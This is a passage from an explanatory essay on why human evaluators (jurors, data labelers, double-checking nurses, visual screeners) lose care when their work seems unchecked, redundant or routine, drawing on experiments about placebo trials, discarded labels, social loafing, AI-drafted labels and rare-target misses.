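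But if acquittal is always right, researchers can't distinguish care from leniency. Jurors who ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone would get a perfect score. Suppose that knowing about placebo trials raises acquittals from 80% to 90%. The jurors may have noticed the missing proof more often, or they may have required more proof to convict because they feared being caught convicting an innocent person. To tell which, the researchers would also need staged trials in which the prosecution does prove its case. If jurors were being more careful, they would convict more often in those trials and acquit more often in the others.

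Stillwell estimates that testing even one feature would take hundreds of trials. Researchers would need about 200 juries in each group, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from 80% to 90% at the 5% significance level.

Placebo trials also pose a risk to real defendants. Stillwell concedes that a juror who knows about placebo trials might mistake a real trial for a fake one and not take it seriously. A practice meant to make jurors more careful could then make them doubt that their verdict has consequences, a doubt that jurors in real trials now mostly don't have. Stillwell suggests using placebo trials to measure how often jurors make this mistake, and that measurement seems essential before any court tells its jurors about them.

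Placebo trials could also settle the original question about mock jurors, although Stillwell does not list this among the features to test. Half the juries would believe the trial was real, and the experimenters would tell the other half it was staged. Both groups would see the same witnesses and deliberate without a time limit. Researchers could then measure how much of the important evidence each jury discussed, and compare wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals.

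### When a higher court will review the sentence

Real jurors can also come to believe that someone else will decide. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985, text on FindLaw), the defendant had shot and killed the owner of a small grocery store while robbing it. At sentencing, the defense lawyers asked the jury for mercy and stressed the gravity of calling for another person's death. The prosecutor told the jurors that their decision was not final because the state's supreme court would review it, and the jury sentenced the defendant to death.

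The US Supreme Court vacated the sentence, holding that a death sentence is unconstitutional if the jurors who imposed it had been led to believe that responsibility for the decision lay elsewhere. The Court feared that such jurors would be less reliable and, separately, biased toward death.

Most of the Court's reasoning concerned the bias. The higher court would review the sentence only if the jury chose death, and some jurors may know that an appeal cannot turn a life sentence into a death sentence. Jurors who were unsure could therefore choose death and expect the judges to correct any mistake. Others might choose death to express extreme disapproval of the crime, without wanting an execution. In a divided jury, those who favored death could persuade the rest to give in by pointing to the prospect of review. Yet an appeal court works from a written record, so its judges would never see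 the defendant or hear the witnesses as the jury had.

The prospect of review can change how sure jurors need to be, because it reduces the expected harm from only one of the two possible errors, whereas an ordinary fall in the probability that their vote is decisive reduces both equally. Jurors who think an undeserved death sentence is nine times as bad as an undeserved life sentence will want to be 90% sure that death is deserved. If they believe that a higher court will overturn two out of three undeserved death sentences and leave the deserved ones alone, the ratio falls to three to one and they need to be only 75% sure. They could apply this lower threshold and still study the evidence as closely as ever. Similarly, a content reviewer whose referrals get a second look but whose approvals are final has a reason to refer cases on weaker evidence.

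The Court had no evidence that the prosecutor's remarks changed the jurors' behavior. It vacated the sentence because it could not say the remarks had no effect. That rule is reasonable when a life is at stake, but the case doesn't show that jurors take less care when they expect their decision to be reviewed.

The rule was also narrow. Justice O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, objected to the remarks because they were misleading, and thought that a state could give jurors an accurate account of the review. *Where's the Buck?* (Hoffmann, 1995) traces the Court's reluctance to go further. In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989), the trial judge had told prospective jurors that the judge, not the jury, would impose the death penalty. The Supreme Court declined on procedural grounds to overturn the sentence. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), the jurors had learned that the defendant had already been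 sentenced to death for another murder, so a second death sentence may have seemed to change little. They imposed it, and an appeal court later overturned the first. The Supreme Court let the second sentence stand by five votes to four. O'Connor accepted that such information might lessen jurors' sense of responsibility, "though we can never know for sure".

### What jurors in death penalty cases told interviewers

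The Capital Jury Project studied how responsible such jurors feel. Bowers's *The Capital Jury Project* describes a plan to interview 80 to 120 jurors in each of fourteen US states, for three to four hours each. When Bowers wrote, the interviews were virtually complete in seven states. In the early findings, many jurors would not accept primary responsibility for the sentence, and many had made up their minds well before the sentencing stage began. Deciding early may be a sign of low effort, since those jurors had not yet heard the evidence about the sentence. But jurors who feel fully responsible can also decide too soon, so this finding doesn't show that feeling less responsible made jurors decide early.

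Indiana juries at the time only recommended a sentence, and the judge was free to reject the recommendation. Yet hardly any of the jurors in Hoffmann's account treated the task as a formality at first. Nearly all of them said it had initially been hard to accept responsibility for the defendant's fate. Most sentencing deliberations began with a general conversation about whether a jury should be making such a decision at all. One woman recalled that the jurors collapsed into each other's arms and cried. Another was afraid before the hearing because she knew "it was gonna be my decision", although the decision legally belonged to the judge.

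These jurors did not sound indifferent, but some felt more responsible than others. The juror who had been afraid of the decision was disturbed by how casually some of the others treated it. According to Hoffmann, a clear majority of the jurors in most cases agreed on a sentence rather quickly and easily, while one to four, whom he calls "responsibility holdouts", were more troubled. The holdouts did not always favor a life sentence, so a juror can feel more responsible than the others without being more lenient.

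Hoffmann concludes that jurors facing a painful choice tend to use almost any information to play down their own part in it, including accurate information about the sentencing process. He recommends telling every capital jury, firmly and positively, that each member bears personal moral responsibility for the decision. Banning misleading remarks, as *Caldwell* does, would still allow accurate descriptions of an advisory role. But he acknowledges that his interviews do not show how a weaker sense of responsibility affects the sentence, and they do not show how it affects effort either. Quick agreement might mean that the jurors were careless, they shared a low threshold, or the case was clear.

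Ross notes that jurors interviewed after a trial have fallible memories and may give answers they think the interviewer will approve of. In death penalty cases, a juror who has voted for execution also has a strong reason to decide afterwards that the judge was really responsible. The juror may have considered the verdict carefully and adopted this belief only later, to cope with it.

Comparing states would not solve the problem alone. In Florida, the jury recommended a sentence after weighing aggravating factors against mitigating ones. In Georgia, the jury itself could impose death once it had found a single aggravating factor, and the law gave it little guidance on how to weigh the rest. If Florida's jurors deliberated for less time than Georgia's, the reason might be their advisory role, their different instructions, or differences in the crimes that came to trial. Comparing juries within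 one state before and after it made their recommendations binding would remove some of these differences. Researchers could then measure how long juries deliberated and how often they asked to see evidence again, neither of which would depend on what jurors later remembered or wished to believe about themselves.

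## Labelers who are told their work will be thrown away

Most labeling is duller than a trial, so labelers have less reason than jurors to stay careful out of interest or duty. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how people do such work when they believe nobody will use it. They hired 2,471 people, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers, who did not know they were in an experiment, had to find cells in images and click on the center of each one.

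The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. The purpose group learned that medical researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumor cells. The narrator of their training video thanked them. The no-explanation group got the same instructions without the thanks or the reason, and with the cells called "objects of interest". The discard group was first warned that their labels would not be recorded and that they could leave, and then got the same instructions as the no-explanation group. They had to acknowledge the warning again in a quiz, and a red message repeated it while they worked. After each image, they read that none of their points would be saved because the employer was testing its system, but that they would still be paid.

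Everyone had to watch the three-minute video and pass the quiz, unpaid, before starting. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image. Each image contained the same 90 cells in a new arrangement and took about five minutes. Chandler and Kapelner had built the images from unambiguous cells, so they knew every right answer and careful workers had little reason to disagree. Accuracy therefore reflects effort more directly here than it does when people judge a defendant or compare two chatbot answers.

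| | Purpose | No explanation | Discard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the center | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Workers' rating of how meaningful the task was (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

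### The size of the loss

Chandler and Kapelner write that workers found 91% of cells on average and that discarding the labels lowered the proportion found by about 7%. These figures come from different measures, so one should not be subtracted from the other. The 91% matches the looser measure, which accepts any click within five pixels of the center. The 7% is a fall of 7.2 percentage points on the stricter two-pixel measure, from a regression on 12,724 labeled images that controls for the worker's country. In that regression, the no-explanation group marked about 64% of cells to within two pixels and the discard group about 57%.

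The averages in the table show a smaller loss of 3.7 points on the same measure. They count each worker once, while the regression counts each image once and so gives someone who labeled 30 images 30 times the influence of someone who labeled one. The loss was probably greatest among the people who labeled the most images. The larger figure matters more to a company that buys labels, since it has to use all the images, but the smaller one is a better guide to how a typical worker reacts.

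The typical worker in the discard group still did most of the job. On the five-pixel measure, the group missed only about two more cells in every 90 than the no-explanation group. These workers had read several times that nobody would keep their labels and that they would be paid anyway, so someone who cared only about money could have submitted a nearly blank image. The software barred anyone who found too few cells on three images, but workers didn't know this, and it rarely happened. Perhaps they kept working because they disliked doing a job badly, followed instructions out of habit, or did not quite believe the message.

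### Why a purpose and a warning had different effects

Compared with giving no explanation, telling labelers the purpose of their work raised the share who labeled at least five images by 8.5 points. It raised accuracy in the regression by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Warning labelers that their work would be thrown away lowered accuracy but had no clear effect on how many labeled at least five images.

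How the workers were paid could explain this difference. They earned the same for an image however carefully they clicked, so a worker who learned that the labels were worthless still had a reason to do the next image, but less reason to do it well. Careless clicking is also quicker, so it pays more for the time spent. Having a purpose mattered most when the pay had fallen to a few cents and gave people little reason to continue. It may have added less to accuracy because workers who were given no explanation already had reasons to be careful. Mechanical Turk penalizes bad work, and some workers assumed the task was useful. One of them guessed that the "objects" were cells.

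But the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. In the table, every measure rises from the discard group to the no-explanation group and again to the purpose group, with two-pixel accuracy 2.5 points higher in the purpose group than in the no-explanation group. The regression may show a smaller gain because telling workers the purpose led more of them to label many images, and labels after a worker's tenth image were 14 points less accurate. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the most prolific workers were hasty, though tiredness would produce the same pattern. The regression's margin of error includes a gain of about 4 points. So the experiment shows that any improvement in accuracy from knowing the purpose was modest, but not that there was none.

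### Who left, and what the warning meant

The warning gave workers a reason to leave, and the share who completed an image was about 4 percentage points lower in the discard group. Chandler and Kapelner assume that those who left would have done far worse work than those who stayed, which would mean the true loss of quality is larger than they measured. But it is also plausible that those who left would have done better work, because people who care whether their work is useful may leave when they learn that it isn't, while people who came for the money stay. Accuracy would then fall even if nobody tried less hard.

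Departures could explain at most about half of the 3.7-point loss on the two-pixel measure if the warning drove some workers away and gave nobody a reason to stay. In that case, about 5% of those who would otherwise have labeled an image left. Even if all of them would have marked every cell perfectly, losing them would lower the average only from 65.1% to 63.2%, and the discard group averaged 61.4%. Departures could explain more if the prospect of unchecked pay also kept some careless people who would otherwise have quit. This rough calculation doesn't limit the larger estimate from the regression, which depends on how many images the missing workers would have labeled. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving the warning after several images and comparing each worker's accuracy before and after, including the last images of those who then quit.

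The reason the remaining workers took less care is harder to identify. The warning meant that nobody would check or use the labels, so both *d* and *p* in the earlier inequality were zero. The work may also have become less satisfying. Chandler and Kapelner favor the lack of checking as the explanation, reasoning that workers who expect no checks have no incentive to click precisely.

The workers' ratings fit that explanation. The discard group found the task about as meaningful as the no-explanation group did, so Chandler and Kapelner concede that the warning may not have had the effect they intended. However, only people who had finished at least one image and stayed to collect their pay answered the survey, so those who found the work most pointless may be missing. A better test would be to tell one group that the employer will check their labels and then delete them, and another that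 the employer will use their labels without checking them. If only the first group stayed careful, checking would matter more than use.

### Ignored, shredded and taken apart

Chandler and Kapelner modeled their experiment on one in *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), in which 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*. The students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each further sheet. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter examined each sheet and filed it. For others, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, or fed them straight into a shredder.

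Students whose work the experimenter acknowledged completed 9.0 sheets on average, compared with 6.8 for those whose work was ignored and 6.3 for those whose work was shredded. The first group kept working until the pay fell to about 15 cents a sheet, while the other two stopped at about 26 and 28 cents. The difference between the ignored and shredded groups was small enough to be due to chance. An employer may therefore discourage people almost as much by ignoring their work as by destroying it.

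If the students had wanted only easy money, the results should have been reversed, because cheating was easiest when the sheets were shredded. But Ariely and colleagues measured how long people kept working and how much pay they wanted, not how carefully they searched. They found no cheating on the filed or ignored sheets and couldn't check the shredded ones.

In their second experiment, 40 male students at Harvard built identical Lego figures for pay that fell with each figure. Half saw their finished figures collect on the desk and built 10.6 on average. For the other half, the experimenter took apart each finished figure so that they could build it again, and they built 7.2 on average. The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people weigh pay against time when deciding how long to work. If they do, fast builders should continue for longer, because they earn more per hour. Students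 who were quick with their first figure did build more when the figures stayed on the desk, but not when the experimenter took them apart. Pointless work therefore seems to have put people off for reasons that had little to do with pay and time, although with 20 students in each group this is only suggestive.

### Later field tests

In *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014) hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to spend two hours typing answers from paper questionnaires into a database. The students learned what the work was for only after they had accepted the job and arrived, which avoided the problem of workers choosing whether to stay after a warning. Some heard that an important project needed the data. Others heard that someone had already entered the data and the researchers were analyzing it, but that one researcher wanted it entered again. The assistant's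 manner suggested that this made no sense.

Among students on a fixed wage, those who thought the project needed the data entered 1,844 answers on average, 15.4% more than the 1,598 entered by those who thought the work was redundant. A bonus of 1 yuan per questionnaire raised output in the redundant job by only 8.6%, though the bonus was small compared with the fixed wage of 50 yuan. The number of mistakes did not differ systematically between the groups, but two-thirds of the students made errors in fewer than 1% of their entries, so there was little room for improvement. Because every student was told that the work was either important or redundant, the experiment can't show whether the first message encouraged people or the second discouraged them.

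In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) studied unpaid volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps scientists classify images. The volunteers answered six questions about each photograph of land in northern Kenya, such as whether it showed trees. Some received an invitation saying that contributions would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms, and the project's web pages also stressed this use. These volunteers answered every question correctly on 49% of images, compared with 35% for volunteers who received no such message. They spent about as much time on the task in total but classified fewer images, so they took longer over each one.

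The purpose had the opposite effect on the paid workers on Mechanical Turk. But only 197 of the 3,300 people invited to volunteer took part, and Lyons and Zhang couldn't separate a change in effort from a change in who volunteered. Volunteers who were instead told they would save the researchers from hiring student assistants also made fewer classifications and were somewhat more accurate, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Perhaps any extra detail attracts people who suit the task better.

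| Experiment | Payment | Comparison | Amount of work | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandler and Kapelner | Per image | Discard or no explanation | No clear difference | 7.2 points lower if discarded |
| Chandler and Kapelner | Per image | Purpose or no explanation | More with a purpose | No clear difference |
| Ariely and colleagues, letter sheets | Per sheet | Ignored or acknowledged | Less if ignored | No cheating found in either group |
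| Kosfeld and colleagues | Mostly fixed | Redundant or needed | Less if redundant | No clear difference |
| Lyons and Zhang | None | Purpose or no message | Less with a purpose | 14 points higher with a purpose |

How people were paid explains some of this variety. The students in Hangzhou could slow down or browse the internet without losing their fixed wage, so low motivation slowed their work. The workers on Mechanical Turk lost money if they did fewer images but not if they clicked less precisely, so low motivation reduced their accuracy instead. Pay doesn't explain everything, because the students at MIT were also paid per sheet and still did fewer when the experimenter ignored their work. But it suggests that measuring only output, or only accuracy, can miss a fall in effort.

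### What labelers for AI companies know about their work

People who label data for AI companies rarely expect their work to be thrown away, but many know little about how it is used. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people selling selfies, recordings of their daily routine and photographs of their identity documents, often without knowing who is buying. Subcontracting makes the buyer harder to identify. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva) describes research by the organization SOMO, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work.

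Labelers who don't know the purpose of their work most resemble Chandler and Kapelner's no-explanation group. If they react the same way, telling them the purpose would make them more willing to continue but might improve their accuracy only slightly. The effect would also depend on the purpose. Chandler and Kapelner chose cancer research because many people would find it meaningful, and a labeler may care less about making a chatbot more concise.

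Knowing the purpose of a task can also help people understand what to look for. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, who often found it confusing to label sentiment or give subjective ratings. When asked what else they would like to know for such questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, and 34.9% chose the platform that would use the labels. Someone rating whether a joke is offensive might reasonably answer differently for a children's app and a comedy site. In that case, knowing the purpose would make the verdict more accurate without extra effort. However, the survey does not show whether workers' labels improve when they get this information.

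Time limits and poor feedback may matter more than whether workers are told the purpose of their work. Chandler and Kapelner allowed 15 minutes for an image that took five on average, whereas the Telus rater had five paid minutes for a video that could last three hours. Workers with a sense of purpose would still lack the paid time to watch such a video, and they still wouldn't know what to improve if their employer's standards were unclear.

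Other recent accounts describe harm to the workers. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told AFP (2025) of spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, and zooming in on wounds to outline them, without mental health support. Silva reports accusations that some intermediaries pay less than the minimum wage and dismiss workers unfairly. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, describes the work as tedious and temporary. These are reasons to improve the jobs whatever the quality of the labels, but they don't measure accuracy, and a distressed or underpaid labeler may still be careful. To show that such conditions damage the labels, researchers would have to give the same items to similar workers under different conditions and compare the results, as Chandler and Kapelner did with their 90 cells.

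A vendor that pays for five minutes per task, however long the task takes, in effect pays by the task, as Chandler and Kapelner did. The experiments suggest that unless the vendor also uses attention checks or pays for accuracy, discouraged labelers may submit as many labels as before but take less care over each one. A manager who tracks only the number of finished tasks would not notice the drop in care.

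## Checkers who count on another check

A company that worries about careless labels can pay a second person to check them. The second person will catch some errors that the first let through, but each may work less carefully because they are counting on the other. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

### When people loaf

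Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, recounts that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope with others than alone. In 1993, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies and found that people working in groups reduced their effort by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, the typical person in a group tries less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contributions, when the task seems to have little value, when they expect a co-worker to do well, and when their work duplicates someone else's.

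Most of this fits the earlier inequality. If nobody can tell who missed a fault, checking the result no longer checks the evaluator's work, so *p* is close to zero. A reliable partner lowers *d*, as careful colleagues did in the labeling example.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had pairs monitor an automated system while doing other tasks, and varied whether they expected to be evaluated individually or only as a team. People who expected only a team evaluation cross-checked the system less often than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures, so a pair did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

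A partner's reliability also affects how carefully people check. In a proofreading experiment described in Cymek's 2024 paper, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. In a simulated chemical plant, Cymek and Manzey (2022) found that second checkers verified much less when they could see the verdicts of an almost faultless partner, but not when those verdicts were hidden. These checkers were also doing two other tasks, which may have tempted them to save effort.

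Cymek then removed the other tasks. In two experiments with about 60 people each, participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When second checkers could not see the first checkers' marks, neither first nor second checkers searched less than people working alone. When second checkers could see the marks, they spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second checkers was statistically significant, and part of it may reflect extra effort by first checkers who knew that a partner would see their marks.

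The second checkers who saw marks also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over 320 images compared with 1.58 for people working alone. In the last quarter, when no targets had marks, they found about as many of the nine targets as people working alone (3.05 and 3.21). The partner's marks may have raised their threshold for adding their own marks without making them much less careful.

### Defects that a robot had missed

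People may also loaf when the other checker is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long.

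About half the students worked alone. The researchers told the others that an industrial robot arm had already checked their boards and that they should correct its mistakes. These students watched the robot hover over a tray of boards beforehand and could hear it moving as they worked. The robot actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had marked defects in red in advance. All 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session were marked, but 5 of the 24 in the last quarter were not.

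Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area and sped up at the same rate, from about 19 seconds per image at the start to 11 by the end. Both groups said they had tried hard, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the mouse as usual but thought less about what it revealed. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed its error, but they missed the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been. A company would not detect this kind of lapse by logging which evidence its reviewers opened and for how long.

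People who are trying hard also overlook things in plain view. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls with no time limit. They missed 22% of the targets that stood apart and 31% of those in crowded clusters, although the T was easy to recognize once found. Mammographers also miss things this way. When their eyes rest right beside a lesion, their next glance lands on it only about half the time. A miss alone is therefore poor evidence of low effort, and the circuit-board result depends on the comparison with students who worked alone.

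That comparison has several weaknesses. The groups differed by less than one defect out of five. The reported significance level of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The researchers advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so different kinds of students may have signed up for each. Their statistical tests of area and time left out the last quarter, when the robot missed defects, though average search times looked similar then too.

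Another possible explanation is that the robot's partners had stopped expecting unmarked defects, because by the last quarter they had seen 240 images without one. Researchers could test this by giving boards with equally rare defects to people working alone. If they missed just as many, partnership with the robot would not be needed to explain the result. On the other hand, students in a laboratory know that researchers will analyze what they do, so loafing could be worse in a factory.

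### Reviewing labels that an AI has drafted

Many labelers now start from an AI's suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to label themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now old models. On the main set of quotes, people with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds per quote and people without them took 54, but part of the extra time was spent answering a question about the suggestions. People with suggestions were no more likely than the others to fail questions that tested their understanding.

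Yet their labels moved strongly towards the model's. As with the circuit boards, the influence did not show in the time they spent. But the labels are a matter of interpretation, so people who accepted a suggestion may have been persuaded by it. Either way, the shift is a problem if a company uses the labels to grade the same model, because Schroeder and colleagues found that the model's measured performance rose when labelers had seen its suggestions.

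Errors are easier to identify when there is a right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 participants, who reviewed carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Those who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Because only rejections require this extra work, it can make people less willing to reject a figure as well as reduce the effort they put into checking. A reviewer might notice a doubtful figure but accept it to avoid looking up the right one.

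People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. That fits the finding that people make less effort when they expect their partner to do well. However, everyone in the experiment reviewed suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without them.

A time saving is hard to interpret when the AI has done part of the work. In the 2025 study *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, people labeling videos took 146 seconds on average when they started from an AI's labels and 190 seconds when they started from scratch. They may have checked less or had less to type and click.

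An AI can also help reviewers decide where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people corrected the positions of objects that an AI had marked in images. On a measure of overlap with the true positions, the AI alone scored 86.9%, and reviewers who couldn't see where it was uncertain scored 88.3%. Reviewers who could see this scored 89.0% and worked 7% faster. The gain in overlap is small, and the benefit depends on the AI being uncertain where it is wrong, since reviewers would give no extra attention to a confident mistake.

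### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. But they checked only 36 doses (1%) independently. In the other completed checks, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as what the dose should be.

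Where the rules required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have helped somewhat or not at all. Where checking was optional, nurses double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they choose to make, but those who chose to check may also have been more careful in general or less rushed. The observers did not measure attention directly.

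In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were present when nurses made their double-check, and the nurses stopped none of them. In 14 cases, they checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it, like the circuit-board students who uncovered a defect and didn't see it. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check that step at all, so paying more attention to the steps they did check would not have helped.

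Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 10 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks and 4 of ways to get nurses to do them. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. According to earlier research they discuss, two nurses may each leave responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. If a junior nurse spots a mistake but keeps quiet, the recorded verdict is the same as if the nurse had checked carelessly and missed it.

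Double-checks also take a lot of time. Westbrook and colleagues put the average at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The benefit is uncertain. An older study, described in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, and its researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them independently.

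### What a second check is worth

A double-check usually stops a fault if either person spots it, unlike a majority vote among labelers. Suppose one checker catches 84% of faults, the rate at which students inspecting circuit boards alone caught the five critical defects. If a second checker is equally good and the two miss faults independently, both will miss 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of faults, so the pair catches 97%. If the second checker catches only 66%, as the robot's partners did, the pair catches 95%. If both catch only 66%, the pair catches 88%, little more than the 84% that one careful checker catches alone.

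The fall from 97% to 95% means 54 faults in every thousand get through instead of 26, so the second checker's lapse has doubled the number of failures.

Checkers are rarely fully independent, because some faults are harder for everyone to see and colleagues often share the same training. Wolfe and colleagues measured how far misses overlap by showing people the same images twice. In one condition, people missed 41% of targets the first time and 36% the second. They missed 20% both times, compared with the 15% expected if the misses were independent and the 36% expected if they overlapped completely. On a scale from 0 for independence to 1 for complete overlap, the average across their conditions ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

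The same scale can correct the calculation for a pair of checkers. The table shows the share of faults that at least one of them catches.

| Checkers | No overlap | Overlap of 0.2 | Overlap of 0.5 | Complete overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both catch 84% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| One catches 84%, the other 66% | 95% | 92% | 89% | 84% |
| Both catch 66% | 88% | 84% | 77% | 66% |

With an overlap of only 0.2, two careless checkers catch no more than one careful checker would alone. With more overlap, they catch less, and they cost twice as much if each is paid the same as the careful checker.

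Two people's misses could overlap more or less than one person's misses on two attempts. Wolfe and colleagues found no images on which most people missed the target, which suggests that different people miss different things, though their experiment was probably too small to confirm this. They propose AI as a second reader for the same reason. Two copies of one AI model would probably share many more of their misses, because they learned from the same data.

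Cymek's mammogram experiments tested this directly with pairs of people. When partners could not see each other's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets. People working alone found 40%, so two of them with independent misses should have found about 65%. Members of pairs each found slightly more than people working alone, and their own rates would combine to about 73% if their misses were independent, so there was little excess overlap in what partners missed. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6 for one person, because a mark by either partner counted.

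Hiding the first verdict, which is meant to keep two checks independent, made little difference to the pairs' results. In the last quarter of the session, they found 70% of targets with the marks hidden and 67% with them visible. However, the visible marks in that experiment were always correct, so the second checker had no mistakes to copy, unlike a nurse who hears a colleague read out the wrong dose.

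## Long runs of approvals, tiredness and rare faults

An evaluator who approves case after case without incident may gradually stop looking closely, even with no partner to rely on. Possible causes include tiredness and habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, just as they stop noticing a ticking clock. Evaluators may also learn that faults are rare and start to treat anything suspicious as a probable false alarm.

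Tiredness, habituation and the rarity of faults call for different remedies, and experiments can separate them. A break should help tired evaluators, but habituated ones might keep approving out of habit afterwards until something unexpected happens. Rarity can matter even in a short session, because hearing that only one case in a hundred is faulty should affect how an evaluator judges the first case.

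### Rare targets

Most of the evidence on rare faults comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it beyond the usual student volunteers, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

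Targets are often even rarer in real screening than in most experiments. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

How often each kind of target appears seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, so low expectations may not explain the whole gap. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands could have both low expectations and little practice, since each kind of dangerous command will be rarer than dangerous commands in general.

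### Less searching or a higher threshold

Missing a larger share of faults when they are rare can be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a shape on an X-ray is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. At an airport where half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with this shape has a 95% chance of containing one. At an airport where one bag in a hundred does, the chance is 17%. A screener who thinks a missed weapon is four times as bad as a false alarm should stop any bag with a chance above 20%. They would stop the bag at the first airport and let it through at the second, even after studying it equally closely at both. Reaching the same 20% threshold takes stronger evidence when faults are rare.

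Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading theory in which people apply two thresholds. The decision threshold is how much evidence they need before they call something a target. The other is how long they search before giving up, which is a matter of effort. Both could change when targets become rare. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, point out that people then miss more targets and also take less time to answer that nothing is there.

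Researchers separate the two using the hit rate (the share of targets people report) and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, or how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The threshold is −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

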